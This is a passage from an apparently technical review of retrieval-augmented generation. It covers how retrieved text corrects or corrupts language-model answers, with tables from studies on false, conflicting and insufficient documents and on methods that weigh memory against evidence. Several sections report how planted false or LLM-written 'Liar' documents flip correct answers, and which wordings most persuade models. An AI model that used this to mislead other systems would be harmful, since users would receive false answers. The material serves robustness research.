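| EvoReasoner, a multi-step search of both | 71.8% | 65.9% | 53.5% |

Retrieved text corrected at least 41% of the errors on one-hop questions but as few as 14% on the difficult multi-hop ones. Facts directly linked to the subject of the question barely helped with questions that require a chain of facts, presumably because the second fact is further away in the graph. Following the links from one entity to the next helped a great deal.

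EvoReasoner probably had an advantage, because Lin and colleagues built the graph with EvoKG, their own tool from the same earlier work as EvoReasoner, and generated the questions from paths in that graph. EvoReasoner's lead over text alone on chains is so large that this advantage is unlikely to explain all of it, but the size of the lead may differ on other collections.

### Keeping memorised answers out of the results

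A correct answer after retrieval does not prove that the evidence produced it, because the model may have already known the answer. This problem grows as benchmarks age, since newer models have trained on text written after the questions. Lin and colleagues show the effect by asking three Qwen models CRAG questions without retrieval.

| Model and end of training data | Film questions | Sport questions |
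|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B, June 2023 | 24.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, October 2023 | 34.3% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, mid-2024 | 43.9% | 32.7% |

When asked for the latest film involving director Denis Villeneuve, the two older models answered *Dune* (2021) and the newest answered *Dune: Part Two* (2024). Accuracy on fast-changing sports facts rose from 3.8% to 27.4%, while general ability improved much less over the same period. A retrieval system built on the newest model would therefore score higher on these questions than one built on an older model, even if its search were no better.

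HybridRAG-Bench builds its questions from papers published after the models' training data ends. An automated process collects papers on a chosen topic from a chosen period and extracts a knowledge graph from them. It then picks a path through the graph, and a language model writes a question that hides the intermediate entities. A check removes questions that can't be answered from the collected text and graph, along with those that depend on phrases such as "in this paper". Because the process is automated, researchers can repeat it with newer papers when newer models appear.

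Three people reviewed 300 of the questions and judged 96% of them answerable and 92% of the reference answers correct. Wrong reference answers probably lower the scores of good systems slightly.

The date filter reduces memorisation, but models can still answer some questions without evidence. With a simple prompt and no retrieved text, the seven models correctly answered between 20% and 44% of the questions in each field. New papers often repeat older facts, and some questions need little specific knowledge. Counterfactual questions, for example, ask what would change if some detail were different, so they reward careful reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B answered 68.1% of the counterfactual questions on artificial intelligence correctly without evidence, and retrieved text lowered that score to 48.5%. Even when every source is newer than the model, measuring the effect of retrieval therefore still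 requires subtracting the closed-book score for each type of question, which Lin and colleagues' tables allow.

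## When retrieved facts make an answer worse

Adding retrieved text can turn a right answer into a wrong one or into "I don't know". Both changes count as corruption. It can also turn "I don't know" into a wrong answer, which leaves accuracy unchanged but lowers precision. This last change was the main reason GPT-4 Turbo's truthfulness score fell on CRAG.

Retrieval can make an answer worse in four main ways. The search can fail to find the needed facts while the prompt forbids the model to use its memory. The retrieved text can be on topic but lack the answer, it can be false, or its passages can contradict one another.

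### The search misses and the prompt rules out memory

Many retrieval systems tell the model to answer only from the supplied text. This helps prevent invented answers, but when the search returns the wrong page, the model might not use a fact it learned in training.

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured how much retrieved passages worsened answers from Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to run on a machine with 8 gigabytes of memory. The test used 37 distinct questions, some repeated, for 147 runs in each condition. When given passages, the model had to answer only from them or reply "Not enough information".

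| What the model received | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| No passages, and an instruction to use its own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |
| Three retrieved passages, unaltered | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Three true passages on other topics | 0% | 100% |

When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model correctly named the San Francisco 49ers from memory. Given the retrieved passages, it said it did not have enough information. It lost eight correct answers this way, all on questions where the search had failed to find the relevant facts. The overall drop was only six points, so the passages presumably corrected some other answers.

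The six-point gap is weak evidence that the passages themselves did harm. It amounts to nine runs out of 147. The two conditions also used different instructions, since a model without passages cannot follow an instruction to answer only from them. The questions were about very well-known subjects, such as the Eiffel Tower, and Fasolino wrote ten of the passages for the test.

When given off-topic passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs, including those on questions it had answered correctly from memory, so the corruption rate was 100%. Declining may be what a designer wants for questions about a company's internal documents, where the model's memory is of little use, but it loses good answers to questions about famous people. A larger model might follow the instruction less strictly, but this test covered only one small model.

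### Related text that lacks the answer

A passage can be about the right subject and still lack the fact the question asks for. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a set of passages sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. A passage stating that Bob's mother was born in New York is insufficient for a question about Bob's birthplace. It becomes sufficient if it also states that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

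The definition does not require a reference answer, so a model can apply it to any question. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. By its labels, the passages supplied with the multi-hop benchmark MuSiQue were insufficient for 55.4% of the sampled questions.

Joren and colleagues found that models given insufficient passages guessed more often than they declined, especially on multi-hop questions. Adding passages also made the models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while GPT-4o's share fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's share fell from 100% to 18.6%, but it probably declined every question because of the prompt, so the 100% is weak evidence of which facts it could recall.

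The models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient. Some of these answers came from memory, some combined memory with a partial clue, and others were lucky guesses on questions such as whether Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie has more members. A system that declined whenever its passages were insufficient would therefore lose many right answers.

Models can also treat missing information as proof that something did not happen. In a 2025 example from *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, a user asked how much Green Fields Co. had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, and the model replied that the company had raised nothing.

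Newer models still guess when they don't know the answer. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) wrote some of the supporting passages to lack the answer, and told models to give a fixed reply if neither the passage nor their own knowledge was enough. The models could answer from memory very few of the 1,802 questions drawn from news stories dated after their training data ended. The share of wrong answers is therefore roughly 100% minus the shares answered from memory and declined.

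| Model | Declined | Right from memory | Implied wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.9% | 1.8% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.4% | 1.8% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.4% | 1.3% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.7% | 4.6% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 47.0% | 10.0% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 27.0% | 4.8% | 68% |

The last column is slightly too high if the passages helped the models infer some answers. Even so, when the instructions allowed them to decline, five of the six models probably gave wrong answers to about a third or more of these questions.

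Longer inputs can make the problem worse. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that as documents grew longer, most models more often invented information about things the documents did not mention. GLM-4.6's rate rose from 10.2% to 78.6%, though Qwen3-Next-80B's fell from 40.9% with 32,000 tokens of text to 15.2% with 200,000. With 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3% for using the documents correctly but still invented answers to 30.4% of the questions about subjects they did not cover.

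### False text

ClashEval, a 2024 test by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, examined how often false text led a model to abandon a right answer and how often true text corrected a wrong one. According to Lai and Huang's summary, the outcome was related to how much the researchers had altered the text and how confident the model was in its own answer.

*RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) tested newer models on 700 multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. Claude 3 Haiku turned each question and its answer into a short reference article, then wrote versions that presented a wrong option as correct. Each model received five retrieved documents and a neutral prompt that did not mention possible errors. The last column of the table gives the lowest possible corruption rate, calculated from accuracy without documents and accuracy with false ones.

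| Model | No documents | True documents | False documents | Right answers lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.2% | 40% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 29.9% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% | 36% |

True documents brought every model close to 100%, so a test with only true documents would have hidden the differences. A model that answered well without documents could still be misled by false ones. Qwen3-32B did better than Opus 4.6 without documents and far worse with false ones. The gap without documents may partly reflect the scoring, since the program took the first letter from A to D in a reply and could have scored longer replies wrongly. That would not explain the 45-point gap with false documents. However, a Claude model wrote the false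 documents, which could have made them more or less misleading to other Claude models.

Yang and colleagues also replaced the documents with filler on the same topic that they intended to be uninformative. Accuracy stayed between 94% and 99%, and they concluded that models easily ignore such text. But Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.3% without documents and 94% with the filler, so the filler almost certainly still revealed many of the answers. The result therefore does not show that uninformative text is harmless.

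The prompt can matter as much as the model. Lai and Huang tested 1,827 questions about events between January 2020 and April 2024, before the models' training data ended. One asks whom Joe Biden picked to lead the US health department in December 2020. The answer is Xavier Becerra, and the false passage named Julian Castro. The researchers compared three main prompts:

- Under the baseline prompt, the model could use both the passage and its own knowledge, and had to give the answer it believed correct if they conflicted.
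- The "Verify" prompt told the model to check whether the passage was trustworthy and sufficient, then use it as the main basis for the answer.
- The "Adversarial-Aware" prompt warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to put its own knowledge first.

The table covers only questions that each model had answered correctly from memory. It shows how often the model switched to the false passage's answer. The model's corruption rate is at least this high, because the table leaves out other wrong answers and questions the model declined to answer.

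| Model | Baseline | Verify | Own knowledge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 70% | 13% |
| o4-mini | 22% | 82% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63% | 80% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 82% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74% | 89% | 54% |

Every model did worse when the prompt asked it to check the retrieved passage. A well-written false passage can be consistent and relevant, so checking for those qualities will not expose it, and the model then follows the instruction to rely on it. For example, o4-mini answered the Becerra question correctly from memory and under the baseline prompt, but answered Castro under the Verify prompt.

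Under Verify, the models also gave fewer right answers when the passage was true. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it declined to answer. One question was about the America First Caucus, which Republican members of Congress Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar tried to form in April 2021. Under Verify, o4-mini declined to answer when the passage gave the correct name, and gave the wrong name when the passage called it the Freedom First Caucus.

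Putting the model's own knowledge first avoided this trade-off for these earlier events. All five models adopted false answers less often, and their accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point, which was not a significant difference from the baseline.

Questions about events after a model's training data ended are harder, because the model has no memory of the facts to rely on. Under the baseline prompt, the six models gave the false answer to 72% to 94% of these questions. Most of these errors are not cases of corruption, since the model had no right answer to lose, but they still replace an "I don't know" with a false answer.

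Lai and Huang tested the knowledge-first prompt on later events with only one model, o4-mini, and 902 questions. The model adopted false answers less often, 75.2% of the time instead of 82.3%, but its accuracy with true passages fell by a statistically significant 2.5 points. On the full set of later events, Verify made three of the six models adopt false answers less often, mostly by making them decline to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's adoption rate fell by 10.7 points, but its accuracy with true passages fell by 15.6 points.

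The researchers also tried a prompt that prioritized the passage without asking for a check, to separate the effects of the two instructions. On the 902 questions, this prompt raised adoption above the baseline in all five models tested. Adding the check then reduced adoption, by 17.5 points in Llama 4 Maverick but only 1.8 in o4-mini. The prompts differ in other wording too, so these figures do not isolate the effect of either instruction. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and graded the answers. GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of Gemini's labels on one balanced sample and 99.4% on a larger set, but no person checked the labels.

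### Helpful, harmful and adversarial health documents

Researchers studying medical questions can use false documents that already exist on the web. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) used 49 treatment questions, 22 on COVID-19 and 27 on general health, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Human assessors had already labelled web documents for each question as helpful or harmful. The researchers added documents that a language model had written to mislead. The model wrote the most effective type, called Liar, from only the question and the wrong position to argue for.

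The table shows how often GPT-5 reached the medically correct position when the user asked a neutral question and the model received one document.

| Document | General health | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 86.3% |
| Helpful | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Harmful web page | 43.4% | 80.2% |
| Liar | 2.6% | 31.1% |

On general health questions, GPT-5 lost at least 97% of its right answers when given a Liar document. The other five models followed the same pattern. The figures without documents are imprecise because they rest on only 27 and 22 questions, but the drop is far too large for that to matter.

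All the models resisted false documents about COVID-19 better than those about other topics. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers paid special attention to pandemic misinformation during training. The models may also have seen far more accurate text about COVID-19 than about, for example, whether duct tape removes warts. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

GPT-5 yielded to the documents more often in this study than GPT-5.1 did in Lai and Huang's test. The prompts may explain the difference, since Lai and Huang's baseline prompt invited the model to rely on its own knowledge. The documents may also explain it, since a full article that argues for a treatment gives a model more reasons to yield than a short news item does. Neither explanation is certain, because the two studies also used different models and questions.

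### Passages that disagree

Retrieval systems usually supply several passages, and often a false one is mixed in with true ones. Fasolino altered some of the three passages in the Llama test, for example to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid, and counted how many of the model's correct answers became wrong.

| Altered passages | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 35.7% |
| 2 | 54.0% |
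| 3 | 72.0% |

When one of three passages was false, the model lost about a third of its right answers. In many of those cases it declined to answer rather than giving a false answer. It declined 31.3% of the time with no altered passages and 62.9% of the time with three. The estimate for three altered passages has a wide range (51.5% to 92%) because some passages contained nothing the program could alter and few runs reached three.

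A model that refused to answer had not always rejected the false text. In 57.6% of the answers that contained an altered value, the model also declined to commit itself. A user who reads that the passage places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, but that there is not enough information to answer, still sees the false claim.

Adding a true document can correct many of the errors that a false one causes. When Amirshahi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a Liar document on general health, with a question worded to favour the right answer, the model was right 1.7% of the time. Adding a helpful document raised this to 39.1% when it came first and 45.0% when it came second. With ten documents, GPT-4.1 was nearly always right when eight were helpful, but it was right 4.35% of the time when eight were Liar documents and two were helpful.

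Yang and colleagues found a similar recovery when the search could retrieve both true and corrupted documents. Opus 4.6 scored 95.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 74.7%, although about 79% of the retrieved text came from corrupted documents. The test was easier than that percentage suggests, because half of the corrupted versions contained only numerical errors or filler and usually still pointed to the right option.

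It is less certain whether models favour the passage that comes first. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a set of 5,781 cases in which passages disagree. In some cases, such as when the passages describe different people with the same name, the right response is a summary that covers every account. The researchers estimated each passage's contribution to the summary using its Shapley value, which is how much the passage raised the probability of the summary's text, averaged over every combination of the other passages.

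In Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of same-name cases, the first passage contributed 69.0% of the total. These cases averaged about three passages, so an even split would have given the first roughly a third. The bias toward the first passage was weaker for other kinds of disagreement. Stronger models also used the passages unevenly, and larger models were not reliably more balanced. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used them more evenly than its 20-billion-parameter version on same-name cases, but was still far from balanced.

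These figures describe summaries, in which a model can draw mostly on one passage without stating anything false. In the health study, GPT-4.1 did slightly better when the helpful document came second, though the difference was mostly within the margin of error. There is good evidence that a small model favors earlier passages when it writes summaries, but not that this preference usually decides which of two conflicting answers a stronger model gives.

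### What makes a model keep its answer

A model is less likely to adopt a false answer from a passage when it already knows the fact. When Lai and Huang gave GPT-5.1 a false passage under the baseline prompt, it adopted the false answer for 33.1% of the earlier events it had answered correctly from memory and for 76.4% of the others.

The popularity of the subject is a rougher guide. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models on 47,299 prompts covering 218 countries. Each prompt stated a false capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the country's capital. In 17 of the models, the memorised answer was clearly more common for countries that people write about more often. Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study, showed no such relationship. The researchers suggest that a model trained on enough text may firmly store facts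 about even rarely mentioned countries. Their measure of popularity, word frequencies from a general collection of text, may also not match Qwen's training data.

Larger models kept their own answers more often, with a correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of memorised answers. Part of this difference reflects knowledge rather than resistance to false statements, because the smallest models could not say who wrote the books in the test even without a false statement. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, avoided this problem by counting only facts that each model knew. Larger Llama and Gemma models still yielded less often than smaller ones, but the instruction-trained Qwen3 models yielded at a high rate at every size.

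Training after the initial stage had no consistent effect. Fouilhé and colleagues found that it raised the share of memorised answers by about 21 points in the Instruct versions of Mistral's Ministral-3 but lowered it by about 13 points in Qwen3. Du and colleagues found that instruction-trained models usually yielded less than their base versions, although the instruction-trained Qwen3-8B yielded 18.1% more.

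Wording can matter more than any of these. Du and colleagues expressed 3,462 false facts in 19 ways each and tested which wordings persuaded models. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" worked better than average, as did formal language, appeals to authority and sentences phrased for a child. Hedged statements, rhetorical questions and reports of what someone else believes were less persuasive. Retrieved encyclopedia entries and official notices are formal and usually cite authorities, so false ones have two of the features that persuade models.

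Fouilhé and colleagues also found that changing only the question's phrasing could shift the share of memorised answers by 80 points or more. In Qwen3-14B, the share differed by 95 points between the plain question format and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". Expanding the false statement into a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to follow it. How often a model yields to a false statement may therefore change greatly from one prompt to another, even for the same fact.

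The user's wording also affects the result. On general health questions, GPT-4.1 resisted harmful web pages 50.9% of the time when the wording leaned towards the right answer and 32.6% when it leaned the other way. Without documents, it was right 92.5% of the time with favourable wording and 66.7% with unfavourable wording.

A model should sometimes replace its memorised answer with a retrieved one. Fouilhé and colleagues use the example of football's World Cup. Argentina's men were the champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before that match should use the result reported on a retrieved page. An instruction to trust memory first would preserve the correct answer about Biden's cabinet, but also the outdated one about football.

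### One false link in a longer question

A false passage, like a misremembered fact, does less damage to a comparison than to a multi-hop question. It makes a comparison wrong only if it reverses the order of the items, but in a multi-hop question it usually leads the model to look up the wrong thing next.

Longer chains also have more places for a false passage to enter. Suppose that 5% of passages are false, and that a model follows a third of the false ones but would otherwise answer correctly. Its error rate would then be about 1.7% on single-fact questions, 3.3% on two-hop questions and 6.5% on four-hop questions. This assumes that each link comes from a separate passage and that the model is equally likely to follow a false passage at every step. A model might follow false passages more often in the middle of a chain, where it may not know the bridge entity well, or less often if the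 false link leads to something implausible.

Direct evidence is lacking on how much a single false link harms answers to multi-hop questions. Lai and Huang used short questions with one passage each, and RAGSTRESS does not cover multi-hop questions. The closest results come from the set of disagreeing passages, where models did worst when they had to reason over conflicting premises. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest accuracy on these cases, 44.3%, compared with 54.6% on cases of plain misinformation. However, the reasoning cases had about twice as many passages on average and included medical diagnoses and logic problems. They show that models struggle to reason over conflicting passages, but they do not isolate the effect of one false link.

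## How a system can choose between memory and evidence

When a model recalls that Tesla died at 86 and a retrieved page gives the age as 87, the system has to choose between them. The better choice depends on how reliable the model's memory is for this fact and how reliable the page is.

### The odds when two sources disagree

Let *c* be the probability that the text is right and *m* the probability that memory is right, and assume that the two make errors independently. The text is right and memory wrong with probability *c*(1 − *m*). Memory is right and the text wrong with probability *m*(1 − *c*). If exactly one of them is right, only those two cases remain, so

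P(text is right) = *c*(1 − *m*) / [*c*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *c*)]

If a search system's text is right 80% of the time and the model recalls a fact with 95% reliability, the probability that only the text is right is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and the probability that only the model is right is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. When exactly one of them is right, it is the text 0.04 / 0.23, or about 17%, of the time. If the model recalls the fact with 50% reliability, the two probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, so it is the text 80% of the time.

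Under this rule, the system always chooses the more reliable source. It can also use the formula to estimate how likely that choice is to be right, which matters because both sources can be wrong. If their wrong answers always differ, the sources disagree and are both wrong with probability (1 − *c*)(1 − *m*). When text and memory are each right 40% of the time, the probability is 0.24 that only the text is right, 0.24 that only memory is right, and 0.36 that both are wrong. Each answer therefore has only a 29% chance of being right when the two disagree. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should decline to answer.

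The independence assumption often fails because rare subjects are hard for both search and memory, as GPT-3's results on PopQA showed. A model may also have learned an error from the same page that the search returns, in which case the system detects no conflict.

Simple systems estimate only part of this. A popularity threshold uses page views as a stand-in for *m*. The FutureBench prompt that puts the model's own knowledge first amounts to assuming that *m* exceeds *c* on every question.

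### A prior that the user sets

In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) build a system around this calculation. They start by showing what is wrong with rules such as "follow the text". Let π be the share of retrieved texts that are right. A rule that ignores π has this score:

score = π × (score on right texts) + (1 − π) × (score on wrong texts)

The net score is the number of right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B, reading the text in the ordinary way, scored 70.5 on right texts and −63.9 on wrong ones. Astute RAG, a method that relies on what the model writes from memory, scored 40.1 on right texts and −8.4 on wrong ones. Ordinary reading therefore scores higher only when more than about 65% of texts are right, and a designer who does not know this share, π, cannot tell which method to choose.

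To measure this, Pham Van and Tran made a benchmark called GRACE from Wikidata facts. Each question comes with four versions of a set of facts. One is correct, one lacks the fact that gives the answer, one replaces that fact with a false one, and one contains both the true and the false fact. For a question about who wrote *The Double Helix*, for example, the false fact names Vladimir Lenin. Since only the supplied facts change, any difference in score comes from them.

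False text suppresses knowledge the model has. On questions that Qwen answered correctly from memory, it was right only 8.2% of the time when it read a false fact, although the prompt said that neither source was automatically authoritative. Pham Van and Tran's system therefore makes the model state its knowledge separately, in several steps:

1. The model writes short notes on what it knows, each confirming, contradicting or adding to a retrieved fact. It does this six times, because a model tends to repeat what it knows and vary what it guesses. In one example, all six runs named Nikolaas Tinbergen as Richard Dawkins's doctoral adviser, while a false claim about Tinbergen's own adviser appeared once.
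2. A small trained network estimates the probability that each note is true and attaches a matching phrase, such as "I am confident" or "I am not sure, but possibly".
3. The model reads the question, the facts and the notes, and reports both what the text says and what it knows.
4. A trained classifier gives each candidate answer a probability of being right. The system gives the best candidate if its probability is above 50% and otherwise says it does not know.

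The user sets π, the share of texts they expect to be right, and the system adjusts the odds of any answer that came from a text. It multiplies the odds by π / (1 − π) and divides them by the same ratio for the classifier's training data, where 25% of texts were right. Suppose the classifier gives a text's answer a 40% chance of being right, which is odds of 2 to 3. If the user sets π to 80%, the odds rise twelvefold to 8 to 1, or an 89% chance. The system would then give an answer that it would withhold if the collection were unreliable.

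These are the scores for Qwen with π set to 25%. USC, which picks the most consistent of several sampled answers, was the strongest competitor overall.

| Method | Correct facts | Answer missing | False fact | True and false facts | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | 70.5 | 37.3 | −63.9 | 46.5 | 22.6 |
| Astute RAG | 40.1 | 24.6 | −8.4 | 30.4 | 21.7 |
| USC | 71.6 | 45.9 | −56.9 | 57.2 | 29.4 |
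| Pham Van and Tran's system | 64.3 | 44.1 | 17.9 | 55.0 | 45.3 |

The system scores a few points lower on correct facts and about 80 points higher on false ones. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the notes, since removing them cut the overall score to 23.6. When the researchers mixed correct and false texts in different proportions and set π to its true value, the system beat the best competitor by about 26 points with 10% correct texts and by 21 with 50%. With 99% correct texts, the lead was too small to distinguish from zero. A user who can only guess at π loses little on this benchmark, because the overall score stayed between 43 and 45 for any setting from 10% to 50%.

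The classifier was overconfident on 10,942 ClashEval cases, 89% of which had altered documents. It gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. On these cases, the system with Llama 3.1 8B scored −29.1, which was better than ordinary reading but worse than the −9.5 scored by a method that ignored the documents and declined 62% of the questions. On questions about housing law, where Qwen's memory was mostly wrong, the system scored 2.0 and ordinary reading scored 11.4.

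An earlier version also failed on a question set that includes comparison and multi-hop questions. Its classifier had learned from single-fact questions to pick names out of the notes, but in multi-hop questions those names are often bridge entities, which link one step to the next. Asked about an author who had piloted steamboats, it answered "Mississippi River". Pham Van and Tran removed those candidates and retrained the classifier, but a developer with a new kind of question may need to do the same.

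### Combining two predictions word by word

Contrastive decoding adjusts the model's choice of each word as it writes. For every word of the answer, the system does the following:

1. It runs the model on the question alone, which gives each possible next word a probability, *p*(memory).
2. It runs the model on the question and the retrieved text, which gives each word a second probability, *p*(text).
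3. It scores each word as *p*(text) × [*p*(text) / *p*(memory)]^α.
4. It rescales the scores to add up to 1, chooses a word, adds that word to both inputs and starts again.

The ratio in the third step measures how much the text raised a word's probability, and α sets how strongly to amplify the change. The original method, context-aware decoding (CAD), uses a fixed α, often 1.

In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking a model for France's capital while giving it a passage that misleadingly points to Lyon. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

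| Next word | Memory alone | With the text | CAD, α = 1 | Halfway blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 90% | 45% | 4% | 75% |
| Lyon | 5% | 50% | 95% | 19% |
| Another word | 5% | 5% | 1% | 6% |

With the text, the model is almost evenly split between Paris and Lyon. CAD makes it nearly certain of Lyon, because the text raised that word's probability most. If the question were about Australia's capital, with Sydney in place of Paris and Canberra in place of Lyon, the text would be right, and CAD would correct the model with the same numbers. The formula gives the same result whether the text corrects a false memory or overwrites a true one.

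Jiang and colleagues write all such methods as one family, in which each word's score is

*p*(memory)^(1 − τ) × *p*(text)^τ

A τ of 0 uses memory alone, 1 uses the ordinary reading of the text, and 0.5 gives the halfway blend in the table. CAD has a τ of 1 + α. The log-odds between two words change linearly with τ, so when memory favours the right word and the text favours a wrong one, the preference flips at some τ between 0 and 1. In the invented example it flips at about 0.96. Any τ above 1 is past that point, and raising it further only strengthens the preference for the wrong word.

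AdaCAD, a variant of CAD, sets the weight α by how much the model's probabilities differ with and without the text, on the assumption that a large gap means the text supplies something the model lacks. Pham Van and Tran tested that assumption on false texts with Llama 3.1 8B. The average weight was nearly the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.345) or wrong (0.343). On the 267 questions where memory was right and the text false, ordinary reading gave a wrong answer 19.9% of the time and mostly declined to answer. CAD was wrong 47.9% of the time and AdaCAD 69.7%. Yet on correct texts, AdaCAD scored highest of the methods they tested, with 66.8 against 55.7 for ordinary reading.

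Jiang and colleagues built TriState-Bench to score the possible outcomes separately. They first asked each model three versions of every question without giving it any text to read. They counted a fact as known if the model got all three right and as unknown if it got all three wrong, and they dropped the rest. The benchmark tests correction by pairing an unknown fact with a true text, resistance by pairing a known fact with a false text, and agreement by pairing a known fact with a true text. Each test has 400 questions per model.

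Their own method, Adaptive Regime Routing, lets τ move to either side of 1. At each word, it compares the model's highest probability with the text to its highest probability from memory. If the model is more confident with the text, τ goes above 1, and if it is more confident from memory, τ goes below 1. How far τ moves depends on how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. In the Paris example, the highest probability is 90% from memory and 50% with the text, so τ drops to about 0.79 and Paris becomes the most likely word at 59%. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, first with ordinary reading and then with routing.

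| Model | Correction | Resistance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60% → 75% | 5% → 33% | 65% → 77% |
| Mistral 7B | 91% → 88% | 5% → 23% | 83% → 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90% → 86% | 1% → 16% | 86% → 88% |
| Llama 2 13B | 87% → 84% | 2% → 17% | 94% → 94% |

A score between 16% and 33% on resistance is a large gain, since ordinary reading and every earlier contrastive method stayed below 6%. But Llama 3 8B answered 92% of the resistance questions correctly from memory alone, and Qwen2.5 7B answered 74%, so most of the known facts were still lost. The routing still goes wrong when a text makes the model very confident of a false answer. Three of the four models also lost two to four points on correction. On Natural Questions, a standard set where the supplied text is always right, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 60% to 48%, while Llama 3 8B rose from 32% to 36%.

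### Drafting an answer, then deciding whether to revise it

A system can also write an answer from memory, retrieve text, and then decide whether to let the model revise its draft. In *Return or Revise?*, Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on 25,870 single-answer questions, more than half of them from PopQA. They graded both the draft and the revision for every question to see which answers the revision fixed and which it made worse.

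| Search method | Repaired | Harmed | Drafts right | Always revise | Learned choice | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural search | 9.3% | 3.1% | 47.4% | 53.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% |
| Keyword search | 10.6% | 3.3% | 47.4% | 54.6% | 56.0% | 58.0% |
| Keyword search, then reranking | 13.4% | 3.1% | 47.4% | 57.8% | 58.8% | 60.8% |

Revision corrected 18% to 26% of the drafts that were wrong and spoiled 6% to 7% of those that were right. The best search method corrected many more drafts than the weakest but spoiled just as many. The balance may be less favourable than in the table. When a person marked 470 pairs of answers, revision repaired 8.5% and harmed 5.7%, and the margin of error included a net gain of zero.

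The learned choice comes from a copy of the model trained to predict from the question, the draft and the retrieved passages whether a revision would repair the answer, harm it or leave it as it was. It closed 36% to 41% of the gap between always revising and choosing perfectly. It allowed about 95% of the revisions that would repair an answer, but also 38% to 46% of those that would harm one.

In most harmful revisions, the model accurately followed a passage about the wrong subject. When asked when the Golden State Warriors won their first NBA championship, it correctly answered 1947 in its draft, but the passages covered the teams of 2015 to 2018, and it changed the answer to 2015. Passages about *The Terminator* led it to replace the correct screenwriter of *The Terminal*. A relevant passage can also lead to an error. One confirmed that Anne Boleyn was Henry VIII's second wife but also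 mentioned Anne of Cleves, and the model changed its answer to Anne of Cleves.

With neural search, the model changed 16.5% of its correct drafts to wrong answers when no passage contained a known right answer, and 2.7% when at least three did. In 86% of these harmful revisions, the new answer appeared in the passages, so checking that the text supports the new answer would not have caught them. It would be better to check whether the passage is about the subject of the question. On PopQA, Kashani Motlagh and colleagues examined revisions that took their answer from passages when no passage title matched the subject and no passage contained the right answer. These revisions made 86% of the correct drafts they were applied to wrong, and corrected almost no wrong ones.

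The value of revising also depends on the system's other options. Systems that chose between the draft and a fresh answer, written from the passages without seeing the draft, did better than systems that chose between the draft and its revision, by about two points for Llama and four for the open model OLMo 3 7B. Llama's fresh answers were less accurate on their own, but they were right on more of the questions that the draft got wrong. Adding revision as a third option brought no significant gain.

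### Whether confidence tracks correctness

All of these methods need to estimate whether the model's memory is right, and most use the model's own confidence to do so. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect. AUROC measures how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

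A threshold for when to search needs only a signal that ranks well, but the formula for two sources needs calibrated probabilities. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) shows on PopQA, with results averaged over instruction-tuned models, that a signal can have one of these properties without the other.

| Signal | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| The model states its confidence | 0.59 | 0.65 |
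| The probability of the words in its answer | 0.41 | 0.83 |
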